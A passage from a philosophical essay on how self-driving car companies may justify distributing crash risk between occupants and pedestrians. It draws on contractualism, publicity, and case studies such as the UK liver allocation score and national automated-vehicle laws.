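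P fails only because of how the townspeople travel. If all million residents did the same mix of driving, walking and cycling, each would face a risk of 1 in 10,000 under human driving, about 1 in 14,300 under Q and about 1 in 16,700 under P. P would be the best policy for every resident, including those later killed under it. But 300,000 people in the town never get into a car, so they face P's extra danger without its protection.

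### Agreement that nobody gave

Philosophers often call this an argument from hypothetical consent, meaning that everyone in the town would have had reason to agree to Q. The term is misleading because it makes it sound as if the company had come close to asking them.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected to this reasoning in a 1973 essay on John Rawls's theory of justice. He wrote that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". Suppose a man would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday because he didn't know its value, and on Tuesday he learns what it is worth. Nobody can force him to sell it for $100 on Wednesday just because he would have agreed on Monday.

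Actual consent matters because the person could have refused. An appeal to hypothetical consent depends entirely on the merits of the policy. If a resident writes to the company to reject policy Q, she has refused, even if she has reasons to accept it. The company can still give the good reply that Q makes her safer, but that is a claim about her interests rather than about what she has chosen.

People also sometimes refuse what they have reason to accept, as a few of those interviewed after the PAMPer trial would have done.

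Hypothetical consent isn't simply weaker than actual consent, because it applies even to a six-year-old, who can't consent to anything. But an adult cyclist could actually agree to the extra danger of policy P, perhaps for money or because he wants to save fifty car occupants a year. Appealing to his own safety could never show that he had agreed, because P makes him less safe.

### Collisions programmed in advance

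Policies that determine whom a car hits are the hardest to defend. In *Selbstfahrende Autos und Trolley-Probleme* (2016), Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin discuss software that weighs potential victims when a crash is unavoidable, to minimise the number and severity of injuries. Swerving into one person to miss three seems to use her as a means of saving the others.

The reply based on benefit in advance is that when the engineers wrote the rule, nobody knew who would be standing where. If people's positions are a matter of luck, each of the four was three times as likely to be in the larger group as to be alone. The rule therefore improved the victim's chances too, so it did not treat her life as worth less than the others'.

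Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin also consider that such a rule could raise the risk for particular groups or create bad incentives. Suppose a car has to hit one of two cyclists and hits the one wearing a helmet, because he is more likely to survive. Helmet wearers would face a risk that other cyclists don't, and some would ride without helmets as a result.

Nida-Rümelin spoke about such dilemmas to Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, whose report (2017) contains a version of the argument. The report compares injury-reducing software, which its Rule 9 permits, to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand but is in everyone's interest. On this argument, the software could be justified if it lowered every road user's risk "in equal measure".

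Taken literally, those words rule out policy Q as well as P, since Q cuts the risk to people in cars by 36 per cent and the risk to pedestrians and cyclists by only 17 per cent. Forbidding Q for that reason would be odd, because pedestrians and cyclists still benefit. A more plausible reading is that the software must not make one group safer by putting another in more danger.

The commission still forbids a car from sacrificing one person to save several, and it could not agree on cases where several people are already in danger. In TUM's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, a commission member explains that the software differs from shooting down a hijacked plane, which Germany's constitutional court had forbidden, because we can identify the people on the plane.

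That difference disappears when the car applies the rule, so the argument depends on assuming that if the rule is justified, the swerve that follows from it needs no separate justification.

### Vaccines and ambulances

The most careful defences of this move come from contractualism, Scanlon's theory that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Complaints against a principle must come from individuals and can't be added together. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer, 2025) gives the example of killing Bob to spare ten million people slight discomfort. Killing him is wrong because his complaint is far stronger than any one of theirs.

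Contractualists disagree about how to count a burden that is only a risk. Ex ante contractualists discount the harm by its probability. Ex post contractualists count the harm in full if they expect someone to suffer it, even if nobody can yet say who.

Johann Frick defends the ex ante view with a case, described in Suikkanen's *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* (2019), in which a million children will all die of a virus unless they get a vaccine. Vaccine 1 would save every child but leave each with a paralysed leg. Vaccine 2 would give each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of surviving unharmed and a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. Frick thinks we should produce Vaccine 2 because it gives every child better prospects. About a thousand children would die as a result, but a parent choosing for a single child could reasonably make the same choice.

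Aaron James makes a similar argument about ambulances, an example he takes from the philosopher Frances Kamm. We let ambulances break traffic rules, even though they will occasionally kill someone, because each of us has a good chance of needing one. If residents met beforehand to choose a policy for saving lives, each could agree to this one for their own sake.

Kamm also considers an ambulance that would save still more patients if it did not stop for a pedestrian in its path. Everyone's chances might improve again, but prior agreement seems much less able to justify running her over. Car companies fall between the two cases. Their engineers decide months in advance, like the residents, but they also decide what the car will do when a pedestrian is in front of it.

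Ex ante contractualism is more permissive than the strict condition, because it weighs people's burdens against each other instead of forbidding any increase in anyone's risk. If the town had to choose between human driving and policy P, a pedestrian could complain that P adds 1 in 30,000 to his yearly risk. A car occupant could complain that human driving adds 1 in 14,000 to hers. Her complaint is stronger, so ex ante contractualism favors P, even though P fails the strict condition.

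Adding policy Q to the choice changes the answer. People on foot or bicycle can now complain that P makes their yearly risk 1 in 20,000 higher than it would be under Q. Car occupants can complain that Q makes theirs 1 in 28,000 higher than under P. The first complaint is bigger, so Q is the better choice even though more than twice as many people have the second one. The company can defend P as an improvement on human drivers only if it doesn't mention Q.

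### The complaint after the crash

Under policy Q, the cars still kill 25 pedestrians and cyclists each year. These may not be the people human drivers would have killed. A cyclist might die because the software misread a reflection that no human driver would have noticed. Her benefit from the policy was a reduction in yearly risk of 1 in 60,000. Her family could accept every figure in the table and still point out that she would almost certainly be alive if the town had kept its human drivers.

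An example from Sophia Reibetanz supports the family. As Suikkanen retells it, a hundred labourers are about to till a field that contains one unexploded mine. Only you can remove it, but you are weak and the weather is terrible, so you would certainly catch pneumonia. The explosion would harm its victim ten times as much as pneumonia would harm you. Each labourer has a 1 per cent chance of being the victim, so on the ex ante view each has a complaint only a tenth as strong as yours, and you may leave the mine where it is.

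This seems wrong, because one of them is certain to get hurt. Reibetanz argues that not knowing which one is no reason to discount his injury. James (2012), in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*, replies that this is a case of easy rescue, in which we shouldn't discount the labourers' claims to be helped at all. That gives the right answer about the mine, but it means that the ex ante method needs an exception where a cheap precaution would prevent a grave injury. Car companies make decisions about such precautions all the time.

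The ex post view has the opposite problem. In the vaccine case, a child who dies has a stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg, so the ex post view seems to require paralysing a leg in all million children. Fried observes in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* that if people could foresee their own fate, someone would reject almost any useful project. For example, most people would reject a new bridge for their town if they knew they would die for it.

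Endörfer defends the ex post view against this charge. When people will suffer comparable harms whatever we choose, he would use the number of people harmed as a tie-breaker. If speeding ambulances kill one person and slow ones lead to two deaths, this favors letting ambulances speed. But some contractualists reject such tie-breakers.

In the invented town, people die under all three options, and the fewest die under P, so Endörfer's tie-breaker favours P. The ex post view counts a pedestrian's death at full value, but it counts car occupants' deaths the same way, and P prevents more of those than it adds outside the cars.

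Suikkanen proposes a view in which people would judge a policy by how it actually affected their lives, but could complain about the risks they lived under as well as the harms they suffered. Under policy P, a pedestrian who reached old age uninjured could still complain about decades of extra danger.

### Experiments on unwilling people

A policy can improve everyone's prospects and still be plainly wrong. Scanlon's example is a rule under which officials pick a few people at random and force them into painful and dangerous medical experiments. The experiments might advance medicine so quickly that the rule would raise everyone's life expectancy as estimated before the draw, including that of the people later picked.

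Suppose a car company similarly lets a small, random selection of its cars brake late for pedestrians, to learn how late they can safely brake. The experiment kills three people a year but prevents ten deaths through the data it produces. If the danger and the benefit are evenly spread, the experiment meets the condition.

James does not think that a benefit to everyone in advance is enough when someone has another reasonable complaint. He suggests that a person's interest in controlling his own body may rule out appealing to the lives saved, however good the odds. This seems right, so benefit in advance can't be the whole test. Someone also has to decide which complaints still count when the odds improve, and they can't determine that from the table of risks.

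### Who counts as everyone

The condition applies to every person, but the town's table has only two groups. Suppose the cars under policy Q are bad at recognising wheelchairs. Of the 300,000 people who travel outside cars, 3,000 use wheelchairs, and wheelchair users account for two of the group's 25 deaths each year. The average annual risk of death outside a car is still 1 in 12,000, but for wheelchair users it is 1 in 1,500. If their risk was 1 in 10,000 under human driving, Q fails the condition because it increases their risk.

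Frick draws a similar distinction between luckless children, who all had the same good chance and lost, and doomed children, whom we can identify beforehand as the ones a vaccine won't protect. He thinks the doomed have a stronger complaint, because nobody can tell them that the vaccine was a good gamble for them.

Rüger (2018) argues in *On Ex Ante Contractualism* that the ex ante view has implications that contractualists would find very hard to accept. One objection of this kind, which Suikkanen also mentions, is that the view makes too much depend on whether anyone has identified the people who will be harmed. A company might know that its software fails to detect some small group of people, but not know which group. If it had never tested its cars with wheelchair users, it could say that, as far as anyone knew, they had the same odds as everyone else, so it would improve its moral position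 by not testing. The ex ante view can avoid this result by using the risks that careful testing would have revealed, and I see no good reason for its defenders to refuse.

Income can also put people in a worse position. In *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic*, Berkey expects that richer people will get self-driving cars first and share the road for years with poorer people who drive themselves. In one of his examples, a self-driving car with one occupant meets a bus on a cliff road. If the car stays in its lane, the bus and the 31 people on board have roughly a 90 per cent chance of going over the edge. If it steers into the cliff wall, its occupant has about a 10 per cent chance of dying.

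Cars that always protected their occupants could still reduce deaths overall, because they would have fewer accidents. Berkey argues that this isn't enough and that firms must also distribute the remaining risk fairly. His objection applies even to some policies that meet the condition. A policy that halved the deaths of car occupants and saved a single pedestrian would make everyone safer, but pedestrians could fairly ask why they benefited so little.

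People also differ in how they feel about risk. This problem doesn't arise in the town example because its figures cover only the chance of death, and nearly everyone prefers a smaller one. But most policies change several things at once. If Q also made car journeys ten minutes longer, a nervous passenger might welcome the trade, while a courier might hate it. In Frick's case, some parents would choose the paralysed leg over a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing their child. When preferences differ like this, saying that a policy improves "everyone's prospects" hides a decision about whose preferences to use.

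### Cost-benefit analysis under another name

If each person wants the policy with the best odds for himself, and everyone faces similar odds, then everyone will want the policy with the best total outcome. Fried argues that the ex ante view therefore reaches roughly the same conclusions as cost-benefit analysis. Contractualists set out to stop society from sacrificing the few for the many, but the ex ante version permits this as long as nobody knows beforehand who the few are.

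Fried is right about the town where everyone travels alike, since a count of deaths and the ex ante comparison both favour P. But in the town as it is, a count of deaths favours P, with 60 deaths to Q's 70, while the ex ante comparison favours Q. Fried accepts that such cases exist but thinks they are exceptions, because we usually don't know how an individual's risk differs from the average, or can't act on it systematically.

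That may describe ordinary accidents fairly, but it poorly describes a company that has millions of hours of driving data and whose software already distinguishes cyclists from trucks and can change overnight how every car treats them. The exception could be the usual case for such a company.

Taking individual differences seriously makes policies harder to justify. With enough data, the company could find that Q raises the risk for 40 night-shift nurses who walk home along one badly lit road. If a policy is ruled out whenever it raises anyone's risk, no policy will ever pass, and the town will keep its human drivers and 100 deaths a year. The company could try to fix the problem on that road, or pay for lighting. If neither works, a defender of Q has to say that the nurses' small extra risk matters less than what others would lose without Q. This argument compares some people's losses with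 others', which is still different from adding up the town's total.

### Safer than what?

A company would naturally choose human driving as its baseline. The German commission does too, saying officials should license automated cars only if they are expected to cause less harm than human drivers. But it also wants these cars to pose as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users, which is a more demanding standard.

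Suppose the company has run policy Q for five years and now proposes an update that would raise the risk to people walking or cycling from 1 in 12,000 to 1 in 10,500. They would still be safer than with human drivers, but less safe than under the current policy. If the company can always use human driving as the baseline, it can undo almost all of the improvement over a series of updates and still say that it has made everyone safer.

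Human driving is also a generous baseline because cars created the danger. A person who only walks might face more risk under every policy being considered than in a town with no cars. Few people want to go back to having no cars, and the pedestrian presumably benefits from ambulances and deliveries. But it is questionable for a car company to take credit for reducing a danger that its own industry created.

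Endörfer quotes a better comparison from the philosopher Yunmeng Cai, who proposes that people can reasonably reject a risk if a similar benefit is available at lower risk. This test compares a policy with its alternatives, so improving on a bad status quo isn't enough. It doesn't settle the choice between P and Q, because moving to Q makes car occupants less safe, but it would rule out a policy that put cyclists in more danger merely to save the company $6 a car.

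### Paying the unlucky

Even if a policy passes, the company may still owe something to the people it hurts. Endörfer tests this with the case of Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies and who loses an arm when a piece falls off a passing aeroplane. Ten million people live under the flight paths, each with a one in a million chance of such an injury, so about ten will get hurt. Full compensation would be $500,000 for each injured person.

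An airline could pay the ten victims a total of about $5 million after the accidents, or pay all ten million residents 50 cents each beforehand and nothing afterwards. The two schemes cost the same, and each resident's expected payment is 50 cents either way. If only people's prospects before the accidents matter, Jeb has no reason to prefer one scheme to the other, and the airline can tell a man who lost an arm that it has already paid him. Endörfer calls this the callousness objection.

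One reply Endörfer considers is that everyone may have a duty to help Jeb. But if that duty only gets Jeb to a hospital, he is still far worse off than he needs to be. If it is as generous as full compensation, the ex post view would permit air travel too, and the ex ante view loses its main advantage. Another reply is that people may be risk-averse and would rather have the insurance. Endörfer answers that at some price, say $10,000 beforehand, a reasonable person would give it up.

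That last answer proves less than he wants. Hardly any company would pay everyone $10,000 to avoid compensating ten people, so in ordinary cases the ex ante view can support paying the victims. But it can't explain why we would still feel we owed Jeb something if he had taken the money.

A car company might say that lower risk has already compensated cyclists. For someone who loses a leg under policy Q, that 1 in 60,000 reduction in risk is no better than Jeb's 50 cents. Suppose the cars seriously injure 200 people outside them each year, with average losses of $350,000. Full compensation would cost $70 million a year, or $100 for each of the 700,000 car occupants. It is hard to see how any occupant could reasonably object to paying that much for a safer journey.

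Compensation of this kind doesn't imply that the company did wrong. A cyclist might be owed the money even if he has no complaint about the policy, just as a German rule makes a car's holder pay even when he isn't at fault. But a promise to pay doesn't make everything permissible. Endörfer imagines someone who points a revolver with five bullets in its six chambers at a stranger's legs, pulls the trigger and then compensates him in full.

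Nobody can compensate the dead. Endörfer would forbid a practice that is certain to kill people if nobody would suffer anything comparable without it, and he suggests that perhaps we shouldn't route aeroplanes over people's homes. Many readers will find this too demanding. It is less of a problem for self-driving cars, because relying on human drivers also kills people.

### Checking the figures

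Publishing a policy can let people find out whether it benefits everyone in advance, but publication can't make the policy meet that condition. Policy P endangers pedestrians even if all of them have read it.

To show whether its policy benefits everyone in advance, the company would have to publish more than the policy and the total number of deaths, because the total doesn't show who died. Residents would need the risk for each group before and after the change, including small groups such as wheelchair users. They would also need the figures for the alternatives that the company rejected, and the figures for Q would be the most useful.

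Even complete figures would take years to show whether Policy Q reduces deaths. It is supposed to cut pedestrian and cyclist deaths from 30 a year to 25, but such numbers often vary by five or more from year to year by chance. The town would need about nine years of data on human driving and nine on Q to distinguish a difference of that size from chance by the usual statistical standard. By then the company would have updated its software many times. The town could find out sooner by including data from other towns and counting injuries and near misses as well as deaths.

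Until then, residents would be relying on the company's forecast. The German commission wants an independent body to review the guidance for programming such cars. That seems sensible, because the company making the forecast also sells the cars.

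## Public reasons and public authorisation

An independent review of the company's forecast would show whether policy Q is likely to save as many lives as the company says, but not why a car company gets to choose between P and Q for a million people. Publishing the policy could help with that second problem even if nobody consents, because critics could examine the company's reasons and a body that answers to the residents could decide whether to allow the policy.

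### Policies that need secrecy

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant proposed that an action affecting other people's rights is unjust if the person doing it could not announce the maxim, or principle, behind it. He was thinking of plans that would fail if announced, because everyone would resist them. One of his examples is a ruler who makes promises to other states but reserves the right to break them whenever his own country would benefit. If he said so openly, nobody would trust his promises.

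Volkswagen's emissions software fails this test. It detected when a car was being tested in a laboratory and cleaned the exhaust properly only then, so it was useless once regulators knew about it. A self-driving car's policy could fail in the same way. Suppose the company in the invented town finds that people in one poor district rarely sue, and lets its cars brake slightly later there to give passengers a smoother ride. If the company published that policy, the district's residents would soon hire lawyers and sue.

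The prospect of publication can also change a policy before anyone adopts it. American lenders must give people specific reasons for refusing them credit. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (O'Shaughnessy, 2023) quotes an officer of one lender, who says that the people who build its models have to ask themselves, when they choose a variable, whether they are "comfortable telling the world that this is what you're relying on". Other analysts doubt that the notices are of much practical use to recipients, but the rule may still keep some bad variables out of the models.

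Kant warned that passing his publicity test does not prove a policy just, because someone with overwhelming power has no need to hide his plans. The company can publish policy P because the people it endangers can't stop the cars, so its openness may show only that it isn't afraid of them.

Some harmless policies also fail the test. A teacher can't announce the date of a surprise test, and a company whose cars stop for anyone who steps into the road might not want to publicise this. The usual remedy is to publish the general policy and withhold the details that people could exploit. Hayes (2020), in *An ethical intuitionist account of transparency of algorithms and its gradations*, treats openness as a duty that remains even when a good enough reason overrides it. One such reason is that the subjects of police software might evade it if they knew exactly how it worked.

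Kant added a more hopeful principle, that maxims which *need* publicity to succeed are in harmony with justice, since they can succeed only if they suit the public's aims. The spring guns are a counterexample, because a hidden gun deters only people who have heard of it, so a landowner who wants to frighten poachers needs publicity.

John Rawls made publicity a condition on principles of justice. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he imagines people choosing principles for their society without knowing what place they will have in it. They must choose these principles assuming that everyone will know them. This excludes any principle that works only if most people are unaware of it. The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick had accepted such principles in the nineteenth century, when he argued that it can be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to recommend openly.

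Rawls's publicity condition also makes it harder to choose principles that sacrifice some people for others, since the people sacrificed will know why. A cyclist under policy P would ride to work knowing that the company had traded his safety for that of people in cars. Rawls later extended the condition to the reasons behind the principles. However, he designed it for a society's basic institutions, such as its constitution, which are very different from a company's software.

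### Four conditions for a fair refusal

The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin brought publicity closer to everyday decisions. In *Limits to Health Care* (1997), they asked how American health insurers could legitimately refuse to pay for treatments that patients need. Reasonable people disagree about how much priority the sickest should get, and about whether small benefits to many can outweigh a large benefit to one. Since no agreed principle settles these disputes, Daniels and Sabin looked for a procedure that people could accept even when they lost. They called it accountability for reasonableness, and it has four conditions:

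- The decision and the reasons for it are open to the public.
- The reasons are ones that fair-minded people would accept as relevant to meeting varied needs with limited resources.
- People can challenge the decision, and the decision-makers revise it when new evidence or arguments call for it.
- Somebody makes sure that the other conditions are met, either through voluntary oversight or public regulation.

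Daniels and Sabin expected published reasons to build up like case law. An insurer that pays for one patient's treatment and refuses a similar patient has to explain the difference. If a car company publishes only its weights, critics can see that it gives half as much weight to an even spread of risk as to a lower total, but they can't see why, so they have no reasons to compare across cases.

The condition about relevant reasons is the hardest to apply, because it depends on who counts as fair-minded. Most passengers will see "Our customers pay us to protect them" as a relevant reason, but most cyclists won't. A decision can also meet all four conditions and still be bad. Daniels and Sabin offered the procedure as a way to make contested decisions legitimate, a more modest aim than making them correct.

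### How the liver score works

The British system for allocating donated livers has been a test of published reasons since March 2018. NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs organ donation, had 781 patients on its liver list according to its 2024–25 report on liver transplantation, and there are never enough livers for all of them.

According to the British Liver Trust, the designers considered three aims, each of which would pick a different patient:

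- Need puts the sickest first, so that fewer people die waiting.
- Utility puts first the people who will live longest after a transplant.
- Benefit puts first the people who will gain the most extra life from one.

They chose to allocate livers by benefit. When a liver becomes available from a donor who has died after a brain injury, an algorithm predicts how each suitable patient would fare over the next five years with this liver and without a transplant. The difference is the patient's Transplant Benefit Score, and the patient with the highest score in the country gets the offer. A patient's score changes with every liver because it also depends on the donor. Waiting time doesn't count for most patients, except for a small group with unusual conditions that the score doesn't suit. According to PSC Support, a charity for people with a chronic liver disease, this group gets about 3% of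 organs, in order of waiting time.

The scheme does not cover livers from donors whose hearts have stopped, which make up about half the total. The nearest transplant centre is offered these livers, and its doctors choose the patient.

The five-year limit matters a great deal, as two invented patients show.

| | Woman aged 28 | Man aged 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Years alive out of the next five, without a transplant | 3.5 | 1.5 |
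| Years alive out of the next five, with one | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Gain that the score counts | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| Gain over a lifetime | about 30 | about 11 |

The man gets the liver, although the woman would gain nearly three times as many years from it. A scheme based on need would also choose him, since he will die sooner without it, and one based on utility would choose her. But the designers wanted the score to reward extra years of life, and it leaves out most of hers.

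### What outsiders found

Seven patient organisations explained the problem in a joint statement, PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025). When the scheme began, there was too little long-term data to look further than five years ahead, so the score underestimates what younger people gain. The statement quotes a 2024 modelling study by Attia and colleagues in *The Lancet Healthy Longevity*. They found that the algorithm favours older patients because it predicts that the benefit of a transplant rises with age. It predicted a greater benefit for older people who weren't ill enough to join the list than for many younger patients with severe disease.

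PSC Support describes a different problem, an unintended consequence for patients with hepatocellular carcinoma (the most common cancer that starts in the liver), which led the agency to adjust the algorithm. These patients are easy to misjudge because a dangerous tumour can grow in a liver that still works fairly well. PSC Support cites a 2023 letter to *The Lancet* in which Attia and colleagues called some of the algorithm's output implausible.

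Publication made this kind of criticism much easier because outsiders could work out how the score would affect patients of different ages without waiting for anyone to complain. If doctors at seven transplant centres had been favouring older patients case by case, the pattern would have been harder to detect, because it would have been spread across hundreds of private judgements, each with a plausible medical reason.

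In the scheme's favour, the patient groups accept that fewer people have died waiting for a liver since it began. But some of those still waiting were suffering badly. One patient, who got a transplant at 27, had planned to end their own life if their condition got any worse.

Publishing the method did not make it clear to patients. The patient groups complain that the calculation is complex and the weight of each factor is unclear, and they want independent experts to review it. Hayes argues that openness requires information that people can both find and understand. A patient who reads the policy may learn that the algorithm considers her age without learning how far her age pushes her down the list.

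### How slowly it changed

NHS Blood and Transplant updated the estimates behind the score in October 2022, and in May 2023 it set the factor for being a hospital inpatient to zero. In 2025 a committee reviewed the whole scheme and asked patients, the public and hospital staff for their views. PSC Support's *NLOS*, a response to the draft report that September, lists several of its recommendations:

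- The scheme should stop using age as an unadjusted factor.
- It should calculate need in a way that includes patients' quality of life.
- Patients should be able to appeal against their priority.
- There should be a tool that lets people calculate scores for themselves.

The charity also noted the less welcome finding that changes agreed more than five years earlier had still not been made. Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the committee had finished and that implementation would come next. The agency's statisticians have been examining the likely effects of the recommendations.

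The scheme did best on publicity, by Daniels and Sabin's standards. A shortage of long-term data was a relevant reason for a five-year limit in 2018, but it grew weaker each year as the data came in. Patients who didn't meet the standard criteria for joining the list could turn to a national panel, which received 149 appeals between 2011 and 2020 (Hakeem, Gupta and colleagues, 2026, *The UK National Appeals Panel Safely Extends Access to Liver Transplantation*). But patients already on the list had no such way to challenge their rank. Enforcement was weakest, since nobody made the agency carry out changes it had already accepted.

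Public pressure can work faster. On 2 December 2026 the same agency announced that children would get much higher priority for adult donor hearts from the following week, according to The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026). The old rule ranked children behind adults for hearts from donors aged 16 or over. Doctors and families had campaigned against it because children were waiting five times as long as adults. The change was good for children, but sick children attract sympathy more easily than most patients, and a fair appeals system wouldn't depend on sympathy.

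The liver patients at least had a public agency to complain to. O'Shaughnessy says accountability requires somebody to provide information, a forum to judge it, and consequences that follow from the judgement. A developer that performs all three roles has an obvious conflict of interest, as when a car company publishes its policy and then handles the complaints itself.

### A friend who is good with money

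Stone and Mittelstadt argue that deciding well wouldn't entitle the company to decide, even if its policy were excellent and its complaints department scrupulously fair. In their example, your friend spends impulsively and likes risky investments, while you invest well and care about his future. You would manage his money better than he does, but that doesn't give you the right to manage it.

A law can also be worth enforcing when the regime that enforces it is illegitimate, as the law against murder was in apartheid South Africa. Similarly, a resident could want the company's cars to keep running under policy Q because they save lives, while denying that the company had any right to choose Q.

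Stone and Mittelstadt think an automated decision needs new authorisation when the software gives somebody a new power. For example, an outside firm supplied American courts with COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. This gave the firm influence over detention, a power that had belonged to the state. An employer who may already hire and fire people can often use software to help without new authorisation.

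Car makers have always distributed risk, so a car company might say that its power isn't new. For example, the shape of a bonnet affects how badly a pedestrian gets hurt. The public doesn't vote on bonnet design, but regulators set standards for how well cars must protect pedestrians in a collision. The comparison therefore supports public rules for decision policies too.

Consent is one way to authorise a power, and Stone and Mittelstadt think it could work for low-stakes systems. They also object, on grounds of fairness, that people with little money have the fewest alternatives and so are the most likely to have a system imposed on them. If legitimacy depended on consent alone, the poor would live under more illegitimate systems than the rich.

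### Reasons everyone could accept

Reuben Binns looked for a justification that doesn't require each person's agreement. In *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* (2018), he argued that people who use automated systems should be able to justify the results by standards that all reasonable people could accept. Rawls called such justifications public reasons. They appeal to shared values, such as equal basic rights, and to uncontroversial science, rather than to any one religion or moral philosophy.

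Binns was concerned with cases where the decision-maker and the person affected start from different standards. For example, a bank turns down a loan applicant because its model predicts that she will default, and she thinks it unfair to be judged by the behaviour of people like her. If each side can appeal only to its own standards, the bank wins because it has the money. Public reasons would give them common ground and stop the bank from simply imposing its view.

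Stone and Mittelstadt reply that this asks too much of public reason. Rawls meant it mainly for constitutional questions, where people share enough values to reach an answer. Automated systems raise much more detailed questions. Setting the threshold for a program that predicts reoffending means trading off locking up people who would not have reoffended against releasing people who will. Reasonable people weigh the damage of prison and the danger to the public differently, and they can't work out from their shared values where to set the threshold. Stone and Mittelstadt allow exceptions for systems that have become part of society's basic structure, and for groups whose members already agree on a lot.

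In the invented town, for example, public reasons can support either policy. A defender of P can say that every life counts equally and that P saves ten more lives than Q. A defender of Q can say that nobody should lose safety so that others can travel more safely.

Public reason can still rule out some policies. A company couldn't use it to defend cars that give more room to cyclists who subscribe to its app. Binns presents public reason as a constraint on power, so it can be useful without identifying a single best policy.

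A British project shows the limits of public agreement. In *Self-driving but guided by people*, Reed, Houghton and colleagues (2023) surveyed more than 2,000 people and held two workshops about a self-driving city bus. They found broad support for several "ethical red lines", including that self-driving vehicles should improve road safety and protect all road users equally. In the town, these two conflict. Human drivers expose everyone to the same risk, while both of the company's policies save lives by exposing some people to more risk than others. Workshop participants also felt strongly that the bus should always obey road rules, while survey respondents wanted it to break a rule if that would prevent an injury.

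### Equal influence

Stone and Mittelstadt are more hopeful about democratic authorisation because voting can settle disputes that shared reasons can't. They object to a company choosing for everyone because it has far more influence over the decision than the people who live with it. Democracy reduces this inequality by giving each citizen an equal say.

Stone and Mittelstadt consider three practical objections. Millions of people can't vote on every system, but they can elect representatives, hold them to their promises and contest what they do. Most voters don't understand the technology, but they don't need to. Parliaments, for example, authorise insurance companies and forbid them to discriminate without setting anyone's premium. The hardest objection is that rich people and companies have more influence in every real democracy. Stone and Mittelstadt answer that legitimacy comes in degrees,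 so an imperfect vote can still provide some.

In the town, the council could rule that no self-driving car may raise the risk to people on foot or bicycle, and let the engineers set the weights. But most voters travel by car, so an equally democratic council might vote for P. Stone and Mittelstadt accept that equal influence doesn't guarantee fair outcomes. The vote would give the company permission it didn't have before. Pedestrians would still have the complaint that the policy treats them unfairly, though they could at least raise it at the next election.

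Such a vote would mean little if the councillors had seen only the total number of deaths.

Opinion surveys can mislead legislators who use them as a shortcut. In the Moral Machine experiment, millions of people around the world chose whom a self-driving car should kill, and they had to favour one side. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, describes a smaller study by Bigman and Gray that also let people choose equal treatment. The share who preferred to save people of high social status fell from 79.7 to 12.7 per cent.

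Hölzer was reviewing a book by Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair, who argue that public opinion should inform the rules for such cars. They report that 81.6 per cent of people in the smaller study still wanted to save the larger number of lives when they could choose equal treatment. Hölzer checked the study's supplementary data and found that the figures appear to be reversed, with 81.6 per cent choosing equal treatment. If he is right, a legislator who relied on the book would have been wrong about which option most participants preferred.

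### What governments have authorised

The United States came close to asking for the kind of openness Binns wants. In September 2016 the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, used its *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy* to ask makers to report on fifteen areas of safety, including ethics. The regulator pointed out that safety, mobility and obeying the law can conflict, for instance when a car can get past a parked vehicle only by crossing a double yellow line. It wanted makers to develop the algorithms for such conflicts openly, with input from regulators, drivers, passengers and vulnerable road users.

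The guidance was voluntary and lasted a year. In September 2017 a new administration replaced it with *Automated Driving Systems 2.0*, which had twelve areas and left out ethics, treating it as a matter for further research. The new document called only for disclosure, encouraging companies to publish their own safety assessments but not requiring them to. Neither document approved any company's decision policy, and although the first called for public involvement, it gave the public no power.

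Germany's 2021 law provides public authorisation for driverless cars. A car needs an operating permit from the federal motor transport authority, and another authority has to approve the area where it will run. The legislature also limited the car's choices, for example by forbidding it to weigh people's personal characteristics. The maker has to document the system for the authority but doesn't have to publish its cost function. This resembles the insurance model, in which elected representatives set the limits and experts choose the numbers.

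Hölzer compares the German law with a United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping, which is binding in the European Union and more precise. It lets a car swerve to avoid a crash only if three conditions hold:

- Swerving is at least as safe as braking, for the people inside and for other road users.
- It won't cause a collision with anyone else in the car's predicted path.
- It won't force another vehicle to brake so hard that its driver can't manage.

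Hölzer concludes that cars should brake by default because they can rarely predict what will happen if they swerve. This is sensible, although he works on the ethics of automated driving for Mercedes-Benz, and a braking rule is also easier for a manufacturer to build and defend. The rule doesn't cover the routine decisions that a car makes all day. A car that passes 30 centimetres closer to cyclists isn't swerving, so even the most carefully written limits leave that choice to the company.

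Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is better suited to choices like this. It requires the government to write a statement of safety principles, consult organisations including those that represent road users, and put the statement before Parliament. The principles must be designed to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make the roads safer than they would otherwise be. The government then uses them to decide which vehicles to authorise. It must also monitor how the vehicles perform and publish its conclusions every year. In June 2025 it asked the public for evidence on what the principles should say.

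The Act doesn't specify how the extra safety should be divided between people inside and outside the cars. Policy P would make the town's roads safer overall, so a principle about total deaths might allow it, while a principle protecting each group of road users would exclude it. Ministers who answer to Parliament would then choose between P and Q, and pedestrians and cyclists could try to influence that choice before the cars arrived, an opportunity the company's posters didn't give them.

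### Does openness win acceptance?

Companies and governments often hope that openness will at least raise their perceived legitimacy. Experiments suggest that it sometimes does.

In *When Does Transparency Generate Legitimacy?* (2014), Jenny de Fine Licht and colleagues gave Swedish participants descriptions of how representatives had reached a decision in a school, varying how much of the process was open. Openness raised acceptance, but representatives who met behind closed doors and then carefully explained their decision usually won as much acceptance as those who met in public. Open meetings did better only when the discussion came close to a democratic ideal, with people listening to each other and giving reasons.

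De Fine Licht also tested whether the effect of openness depends on the subject of the decision, in *Policy Area as a Potential Moderator of Transparency Effects* (2014). Openness was less likely to increase acceptance when a decision involved trade-offs many people find offensive, such as lives against money, than when it concerned something like leisure facilities. This is discouraging for a company that hopes to gain acceptance by publishing how its cars trade off lives.

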